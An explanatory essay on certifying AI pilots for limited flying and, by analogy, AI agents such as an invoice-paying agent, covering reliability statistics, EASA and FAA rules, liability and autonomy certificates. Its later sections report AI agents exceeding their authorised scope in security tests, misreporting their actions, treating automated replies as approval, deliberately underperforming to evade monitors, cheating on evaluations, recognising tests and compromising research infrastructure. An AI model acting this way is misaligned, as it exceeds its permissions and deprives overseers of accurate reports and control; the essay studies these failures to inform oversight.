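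If an assessor has a detailed log but only a general prior belief about the total error rate, a single error reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. The assessor can restore it by justifying a minimum rate for each type of error. The parcel aircraft's operator should therefore log misses and false alarms separately from the start, with enough sensor data to tell them apart.

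### What a proof can replace

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. The developer might prove that whenever the estimated visibility falls below 5.7 miles, the parcel aircraft's monitor raises the alarm within a second. Testers then don't need to use exits from the envelope to test the alarm logic and can concentrate on whether the visibility estimate is right. Johnson and Butler point out in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system to allow them, which is another reason to keep the monitor simple.

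The proof applies to a mathematical description of the monitor and its surroundings. If the cameras report 7 miles when the true figure is 4, even a correctly proven monitor will stay silent. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes, and that finding one doesn't show how often the system will fail. For the parcel aircraft, most missed exits would probably come from wrong estimates, so a proof might not reduce the 299 exits much. But it could supply part of the prior confidence that reduces them to 83.

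### Approving a limited amount of flying

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020) also recommends adding powers in supervised stages when a system is too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. An authority can increase the number of permitted flights in the same way. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", which permits a limited amount of driving at each stage and uses the results to decide how much to permit next. The authority then needs to know only how likely the system is to get through the next stage, which takes far less evidence than a claim about its whole service life.

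A theorem in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), also by Salako and Muhammad, gives the worst-case answer. Suppose the parcel aircraft's monitor has caught 300 exits without a miss, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that it met its 0.1% goal. The chance that it catches all of the next 30 is then at least about 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to exits with no prior belief about the monitor, gives 91%.

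Thirty exits correspond to about 1,500 flight hours, which the ten aircraft would fly in less than two months. An authority could approve that many hours, check every exit for misses, and recalculate before approving more. The 97% would no longer apply if low sun or freezing haze was missing from the first 300 exits but would be common in the next two months.

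## What do aviation rules allow today?

Neither Europe nor the United States has a rule written for flying those 1,500 hours with a remote pilot who is free to do other work. European regulators are drafting rules for AI in aviation, starting with systems that leave a human in charge. The FAA has no separate rules for AI pilots, so American developers put their systems through the same certification as other aircraft equipment.

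### Europe's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications into levels by how much a person still decides, as it outlined in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's latest guidance, explains how EASA divides Level 3 in two.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
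| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or choose an action | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and carries them out | Oversees the AI and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Steps in from a distance when the system raises an alert |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Takes no part in the operation |

The parcel aircraft belongs at Level 3A because its remote pilot may look away until an alarm sounds. If the pilot had to watch throughout the flight and could override the software at any time, the same aircraft would probably count as Level 2. A developer can therefore lower an aircraft's level by giving the pilot more to do, without changing any code.

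EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, stop at Level 2. Comments closed in March 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Nobody can get an approval under these rules until both proposals become law, and even then the rules wouldn't cover the parcel aircraft's unsupervised flights.

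The proposal would formally require a defined operational domain and representative data, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. The software couldn't keep learning in service, but developers could retrain it on the ground and release the result as a documented update.

EASA also intends to limit, at first, how critical an AI system's job may be. That limit alone could exclude an AI pilot, because a bad landing can destroy the aircraft. A developer might try to satisfy it by showing that an independent monitor and a conventional fallback would catch the AI's dangerous errors, but would then have to prove that both work when the AI fails.

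EASA wants the human overseer to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It suggests authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds would have been hard to defend as realistic.

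The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Given the technology's current maturity, it opposes rules that could give an AI system even limited authority over a flight. It also worries that an AI system at the edge of its domain may stop giving answers, or invent one without telling the crew. A good run-time monitor would partly address this concern, but not the association's objection to Level 3 itself.

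### What the concept paper adds

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and took comments on it until 12 August. A concept paper shows developers the agency's thinking but has no legal force. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, as the dogfighting agents on the X-62A did.

The operational domain, the set of conditions a system is declared able to handle, matters more here than in ordinary certification. With conventional software, an examiner can trace each behaviour to a written requirement. Nobody can do that for a neural network, so EASA would instead let the developer show that the behaviour took place within the declared conditions, as *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains. Because those conditions replace the missing requirements, forgetting to list one, such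 as air temperature, would weaken the whole case for approval.

The concept paper describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system imitates a watchful human. Delegated oversight is close to a run-time monitor, but remote oversight also depends on one, because the person can't respond to a danger that triggers no alert. If the monitor misses one in 100 exits from the operational envelope, neither kind of oversight will catch that exit.

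EASA also proposes to give credit for a *net safety benefit*. Authorities traditionally consider what happens when equipment fails and give no credit for accidents it might prevent. An AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step less demanding, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This might help a program that warns pilots about other aircraft, but probably not an AI pilot that lands the aircraft.

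Regulators can already certify some AI without new rules. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements an authority writes for a feature that existing rules didn't anticipate. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency's AI programme manager thought an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. A pilot would still have to fly an aircraft equipped with it.

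Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, and expects to approve Level 3B in 2050. His account is second-hand, and EASA's roadmap is more than three years old, but if those dates are right, the parcel aircraft is at least nine years from service in Europe.

### Using the existing American rules

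The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. To add an automatic flying system to an existing model, a company normally applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the modification.

The company and the FAA first agree on which rules apply, including any special conditions. They then agree on a *means of compliance* for each rule, the kind of test, analysis or inspection that will count as proof. They record their positions on difficult questions in *issue papers* until they settle the matter. The company then has to produce the evidence, and the FAA decides whether it is good enough.

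This process can already limit an aircraft to certain weather. An aircraft's flight manual states the kinds of operation the FAA has approved, such as flight by day or night, under visual or instrument flight rules, and in icing. Section 91.9 of the federal aviation regulations prohibits operating the aircraft outside the manual's limits. The FAA could put much of the parcel aircraft's envelope into such a manual without a new law.

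Releasing the human from watching is harder, because that duty comes from the operating rules, which certifying the equipment doesn't change. Section 91.113 requires each person operating an aircraft to keep a lookout for other aircraft whenever the weather permits, even under instrument flight rules. An envelope limited to clear weather therefore covers the conditions in which a lookout is required. The operator would need an exemption, or a new rule that let a detection system keep the lookout. The FAA's category of alternative automation fits this arrangement, but it comes from a statement of principles, which can't grant permission.

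### Reliable Robotics

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is trying to certify a system that flies a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop often used for cargo. The system uses conventional automation, meaning engineers specify its behaviour instead of training a network to produce it. The company said in April 2026 that the FAA had accepted its certification plans and means of compliance and had closed its issue papers. By that account, the FAA and the company agree on what the company must prove, but the company is still submitting the proof.

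The company's first product will keep a pilot in the cockpit. According to *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, the pilot will supervise through a touchscreen while the system starts the engine, taxis, takes off and lands. In October 2026 the company hoped to get this approved within 18 to 24 months, and expected approval to fly with nobody on board to take at least three years. The FAA hasn't confirmed these targets.

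In November 2023, after getting permission to test, Reliable flew a Caravan with no one on board for 12 minutes at Hollister, California. The plane took off and landed by itself, with a remote pilot 50 miles away. *Pilotless airplane tested at Hollister airport* reports that the remote pilot had no manual flying controls and chose from a menu of commands. The system checked each command for dangerous speeds and closeness to the ground. This design avoids hand flying over a delayed link, but the pilot can't do anything that isn't on the menu.

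The company flew another demonstration at Albuquerque's main airport in autumn 2026, as part of a federal programme that collects data for future rules. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA didn't say how long the flight lasted or whether it carried a safety pilot. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test relied on remote supervision alone.

Reliable also reverses the order in which people earn their ratings. Student pilots start in clear weather because looking out of the window is the easiest way to fly. Reliable's Caravan is set up to fly under IFR in all classes of airspace, with a remote pilot who answers controllers and is responsible for safety (Oxford, 2026, *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*). Conventional automation already navigates by instruments, and under IFR a controller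 helps it avoid some of the other traffic. The hard part for such a machine may be clear weather, when it can meet light aircraft that no controller is directing. Reliable is developing a radar to detect these aircraft and hopes to have it certified by the end of 2027.

### Merlin

Merlin, a Boston company, uses machine learning in its system and began its civil certification in New Zealand. The software listens to air traffic controllers, replies by radio and flies the aircraft. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* describes a flight in an experimental Caravan with a test pilot in the left seat. A mock controller gave the instructions, and the aircraft began a turn only after the test pilot said "Authorize".

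Requiring the pilot's authorisation is a useful safeguard. If the controller says "turn left heading two one zero" and the software transcribes it as "three one zero", a pilot who was listening can refuse the turn. If Merlin later removes the authorisation, the aircraft will act on the software's transcription errors unless something else catches them.

In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and its communication system had reached the third "stage of involvement" with New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. The stages are reviews of how a company develops its software. In the third, the authority checks whether the company has tested the software against its requirements, and a final review normally follows. Merlin and the authority have also agreed on what evidence the learned language processing will need, but Merlin hasn't announced that the software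 has met those evidence requirements.

New Zealand is coordinating this work with the FAA under an agreement between the two countries, which could make American acceptance easier but doesn't guarantee it. In August, Merlin also received a certificate that lets its engineers approve certain design changes, but the certificate doesn't approve the AI pilot. AVweb's *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* explains that the certificate applies to the company as an engineering organisation, and that Merlin will agree the scope separately for each project.

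Merlin and GE Aerospace also plan to put Merlin's software in the KC-135, a US Air Force tanker. They want to support smaller crews first, then a single pilot, and eventually no crew, according to Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered uncrewed flight under development by GE Aerospace, Merlin*. In September 2025, they were still working out how and when to integrate the software. The Air Force decides for itself whether its aircraft are fit to fly, so its approval wouldn't allow an airline to use the same system.

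Reliable has a clearer published plan than Merlin for moving the pilot to the ground, while Merlin is doing more to establish how an authority can approve a learned component. Neither company has yet announced a certificate for its complete system.

A third developer, Joby Aviation, has flown further than either, still with human supervision. In 2026, its automated Caravan crossed the United States in stages, covering 3,199 miles. According to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, the onboard safety pilot made no control inputs, and the aircraft changed its route to avoid thunderstorms. Case, in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, adds that a pilot on the ground remained in charge and talked to controllers. Joby counts more than 800 hours of automated flight. Even if all those hours had been flown without failure on a single software version, they would support only a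 claim of less than one failure per 267 hours.

### Who answers for the flight at takeover?

In the United States, section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot the final say over it. The international rules of the air put the same responsibility on the pilot in command "whether manipulating the controls or not". Switching on an autopilot doesn't transfer that responsibility to its manufacturer.

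A pilot in command isn't necessarily at fault for an accident. If the parcel aircraft's software handed over control two seconds before a collision, an investigator or a court would still have to ask what a careful pilot could have done. The manufacturer might also have to pay for damage that a defective product caused. But the rule is based on the pilot being able to know what the aircraft is doing, so it becomes less fair when an operator encourages the pilot to do other work or look after ten aircraft.

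Britain treats cars differently. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds. The company behind the feature is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The user still has other duties, such as insuring the car and staying fit to take over.

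The car can ask the user to take control within a set time, and responsibility then depends on the clock.

| Moment | Remote pilot in command of an aircraft | User-in-charge of a car in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is in control and no alarm has sounded | Responsible for the flight | Immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
| The machine has asked for a takeover and time remains | Responsible for the flight | Still immune, but must prepare to take over |
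| The human takes over | Responsible for the flight | Responsible as the driver |
| Time runs out and nobody has taken over | Responsible for the flight | Immunity ends, though the car must still deal with the situation safely |

The British arrangement is fairer to someone whom the law has allowed to look away, but in an aircraft it would give the remote pilot a reason to delay taking over. Suppose the pilot has 60 seconds to take over and understands the problem after 20. If legal responsibility passes with the controls, waiting another 40 seconds may be safer for the pilot's career, even though the aircraft would fly more than a mile closer to the cloud in that time. An aviation version would need to protect a pilot who takes over early and acts reasonably in a situation that the machine created.

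The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, and its Scottish counterpart jointly recommended the immunity for car users in 2022. The Law Commission of England and Wales has since taken up the legal problems of autonomous flight, including rules that assume a human pilot and who is liable when a system flies the aircraft. The 2024 Act covers only road vehicles, so a remote pilot can't rely on it. EASA also leaves responsibility open for advanced automation, listing "who remains responsible" among the questions that authorities should ask developers.

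### The approval that is still missing

As of October 2026, no civil aviation authority appears to have approved a machine-learning system to act as the pilot in specified weather conditions without human supervision. Public announcements are an imperfect guide, and a small drone or military project could be an exception. None of the best-known programmes meets all these criteria.

Garmin Autoland can fly and land an aircraft without supervision, but the FAA approved it for emergencies, and it doesn't use machine learning to fly. China's aviation authority went further in 2023, when it certified the EHang EH216-S, a small electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. The aircraft follows preset routes while staff monitor it from the ground. Its certification shows that an authority will approve a pilotless aircraft for limited operations, but provides little evidence about software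 that has learned to make a pilot's decisions.

The parcel aircraft's operator could most realistically seek approval for a supervised system with a pilot on board, limited to daytime flight in clear weather. The operator could then use evidence from these flights about alarms and takeovers to apply for wider permission. Until it received that permission, it would still be paying a pilot for every aircraft.

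## Can AI agents outside aviation be certified in the same way?

In most lines of work, a company can connect an *AI agent* to its accounts without outside approval, so it doesn't have to show an examiner any of the evidence that the parcel aircraft's developer would need. These agents are language models that use tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, step after step until they finish a task, which can take hours.

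Suppose a company wants an agent to check suppliers' invoices against its orders and pay the invoices. The agent would handle routine invoices and an accountant would handle the rest, much as the remote pilot handles flights that leave clear weather. Each part of a limited aviation approval has a counterpart here.

| Part | Parcel aircraft | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | Limits on place, visibility, wind, traffic and so on | Match invoices to orders, using only the invoice folder, the order database and the payment system. Pay known suppliers up to £500. Work for at most two hours. |
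| Envelope exit | Visibility falls below 5 miles | The agent opens another folder or tries to pay a new supplier |
| Takeover | The remote pilot takes control | The agent pauses until the accountant approves, refuses or does the work |
| Fallback | Turn back and land | Finish or cancel the current payment, leave the records consistent and stop |

### A certificate for autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and sort agents by the role left for the user.

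| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
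| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

An agent's level of autonomy doesn't depend on its ability. A simple program that does calculations all night has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. The parcel aircraft's remote pilot, who acts only when the system raises an alarm, is closest to an approver.

To get a certificate, the developer gives a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*. This case resembles the dependability cases that Tate and colleagues proposed, but it claims only that the agent will behave at or below the stated level of autonomy. The third party runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the results support the case. The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer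 who adds a tool for editing databases, for example, has to apply again, though a small change might get a quicker review.

This certificate covers about half of what a limited licence would. A company could learn from it that the invoice agent asks before taking consequential actions, but not whether the agent reads invoices correctly. The level is also a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

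They suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a threshold, a standby user answers its requests for approval, then gives advice, and so on until it passes. Its level is set by the least help it needs to pass. But the help an agent needs can differ from the help it asks for. An invoice agent that guesses badly whenever it is unsure would fail alone and pass once an adviser corrected it, so it might be placed at Level 3 without ever consulting anyone. To test whether an agent stops at the edge of its envelope, an examiner has to set tasks that it could finish by breaking a limit, and count how often it stops.

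*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) noted that the field had no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify agents, takes up Feng and colleagues' argument that capability benchmarks are not enough and that tests should measure how much human involvement an agent requests.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts less weight on testing before approval. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had introduced a 24-hour review before wider use of Mythos Preview inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute therefore wants staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorisation, which is close to approving the parcel aircraft for 1,500 hours at a time.

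OpenAI already uses a similar staged process internally. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available to staff as coding agents. However, OpenAI both sets the criteria and judges the results.

### Which limits can software check?

Some of the invoice agent's limits are easier to check than visibility. The payment system has the exact amount of each payment, so it can refuse one of £501 before any money moves, without a forecast or a safety margin. The company still has to consider combinations of permissions, because an agent that can both read suppliers' bank details and send email can send those details to a stranger, even if each permission is harmless alone.

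The permitted task is much harder to define. Suppose the agent finds an invoice with no matching order. It could email the supplier, ask the accountant, or search the manager's inbox for an explanation. A human clerk would know not to search the inbox, even if nobody had said so. No instrument measures how far an action lies from "checking invoices", so a monitor has to interpret the action, probably with another language model that can also misinterpret it.

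Even professional testers can leave this boundary unclear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation on a simulated network and gave the agents internet access to download tools. AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions were not independent failures, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. OpenAI reports that nobody told the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use the internet access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

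A time limit seems to be the simplest condition to set, and a measurement from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, might supply one. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of nearly five hours. METR's first estimate for the same model at 80% success was only about 27 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

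Neither horizon would be strict enough as a limit on a certificate. If the company gave the agent tasks at its 50% horizon, the agent would fail half of them, and at its 80% horizon it would fail one in five. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and if the curve through those two points continued to higher success rates, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than ten seconds. The data can't support extrapolating that far, but the estimate gives an idea of the gap between the reliability these horizons measure and the reliability that regulators expect of aircraft equipment.

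A horizon also counts all failures equally, whether the agent gives up or pays the wrong supplier. It is measured in what Anthropic calls an idealised setting, where the agent has no human to consult and its actions have no real consequences.

### Acting outside the scope

Weather can carry an aircraft out of its operational envelope, but an AI agent can leave its envelope through its own actions even when conditions stay the same. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before its release in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulation, the model completed an attack outside the scope of a security test in about 29% of runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally made such attacks after AISI made the scope explicit in the instructions. For these tests,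 AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's comes from ordinary coding work and the other from a hacking exercise with safeguards off. Good compliance in one kind of work is apparently weak evidence of good compliance in another, so a certificate would have to name the kind of work in which the agent was tested.

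OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. In some tests it also failed to report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain finds it hard to balance this persistence with staying within limits. Persistence helps an agent work round a broken web page, but it may also lead the agent to do things it isn't authorised to do.

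It is encouraging that the model was kept from the next stage after it failed a limited-scope test. But the news reports don't give its scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell.

### Pausing for a person

The agent can safely pause for an hour while the accountant looks at the invoice, so there is little of the time pressure that makes takeovers dangerous in aircraft and cars. A more likely problem is that the accountant will stop reading the agent's requests and approve them anyway. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping, and about misaligned agents that might exploit it to get risky actions approved.

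Anthropic has measured how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between the user's messages, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions they missed.

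People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. In agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not stop at the right moments. An examiner would want separate counts of the times it failed to ask when it should have and the times it asked unnecessarily, as with a run-time monitor.

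OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when its researchers gave agents tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successful ones involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier did the counting and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and an intervention could be a hint or a rescue. Even so, an examiner who counted only the successes would credit the agents with work that people had partly done. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, which means many of them, like remote pilots, oversee several machines that may need help at once.

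The payment system should also accept an approval only if the accountant enters it somewhere the agent can't write, and should treat silence or a vague answer as a refusal. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra's reports of its actions were also not always accurate, so the accountant should work from the system's own logs.

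Speed matters again if an agent goes ahead without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take 900 more actions in that time. A monitor that pauses the agent automatically and lets a person decide whether it may resume would avoid most of this delay. The X-62A's safety trips work in much the same order.

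### Stopping without a mess

Stopping an agent is easy, but it may leave work half done. If the invoice agent has paid 30 of 50 suppliers and recorded none of the payments, whoever restarts the job may pay those 30 again. Database engineers solved a similar problem with the *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. The agent could draft its payments, and a conventional program could release and record them one at a time, in a way that makes an interrupted payment safe to retry.

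That program should also restore the records after an emergency shutdown. Feng and colleagues leave open how an emergency off-switch should shut an agent down. Cutting the agent off at once may leave the accounts inconsistent, but giving it a few minutes to finish properly is unwise if someone pressed the switch because it was misbehaving. If a separate program restores the records, the company can cut the agent off immediately. The parcel aircraft's fallback, a conventional autopilot, also doesn't depend on the AI.

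Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions takes about four irreversible ones. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual actions, and Anthropic can see little of what its customers' systems do afterward. Holding irreversible actions until a person approves them would make most interruptions harmless.

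### When the agent recognises the exam

A human pilot probably flies more carefully knowing that an examiner is in the next seat. This does limited harm to the test, since extra care can't replace the skill needed to land well in a crosswind. It is a bigger problem when testing whether an AI agent stays within its scope, because an agent that is able to comply may do so during the test but not elsewhere.

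Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best model could tell the test from the real conversation in about 83% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability seems to grow with model size. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. All the models in the study distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal processing.

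The clues that tell an agent it is being tested can be hard to remove. AISI found that an agent in an isolated test environment could identify the institute by name and reconstruct a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure both how recognisable each test is and how well each model recognises tests. An examiner could use it to discard the most recognisable tests.

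A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. The model might behave better because it expects someone to check, or attack more freely because it has worked out that the targets aren't real. AISI names this awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results.

Suppose the invoice agent stays within its scope in 1,000 test runs. The zero-failure bound would put its violation rate below 0.3%. But if the agent recognised 900 of the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 provide any information about real work, and the examiner doesn't know which ones they are. With only 100 informative runs, the bound rises to 3%.

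The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulation, has already happened. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent that relaxes its limits whenever it believes a situation is fake is therefore dangerous in real situations.

Reading the agent's written reasoning helps, but it isn't enough. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. Good scores aren't enough either, because the agent may have cheated. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and reviews the transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results.

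A company can rely less on exams by enforcing limits from outside the agent, as run-time assurance does in aircraft. A payment system with a £500 limit rejects a £501 payment however the agent interprets its situation. But while a dogfighting agent can only send commands to an aircraft's controls, a software agent may be able to write and run code, and its monitor is also code. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping. The permission system therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't access.

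I think a useful certificate is achievable for an agent as narrow as the invoice checker, because its safety can depend mostly on permissions and transactions and less on the model's judgement. An agent with a web browser, a command line and a whole day to work is harder to certify, because nobody knows how to measure most of its envelope.

### What is easier than in aviation

Running a test again costs very little. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI ran that model 12 times against a simulated company network, and a median run took about 15 hours and $168 worth of computing. Running it 299 times, enough to support a failure rate below 1% if all runs succeed, would cost about $50,000, and the runs could all happen at once with enough computers. However, they would show only how the model behaves on that one network, which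 took AISI five months to build, so most of the expense lies in creating new situations to test.

Simulation is also less of a problem for the invoice agent than for an AI pilot. No simulated runway reproduces every gust, but the invoice agent works in software, so an examiner can copy the real order database and payment system and leave the bank disconnected. The examiner can also save the agent's state in the middle of a task, change one invoice, and restart from the same point as often as necessary. The copy still lacks real suppliers who answer emails, and the missing replies may be one of the clues that let the agent recognize the test.

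An AI agent's past work is also easier to search. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned its evaluation transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An airline could not review 9.2 million flights in such detail. However, an AI reviewer can also miss things.

Suspending an agent is quick, but its work may move to other agents. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted Astra to more secure environments, and over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop. A company that suspends its invoice agent should likewise expect staff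 to pass the invoices to another agent that nobody has examined.
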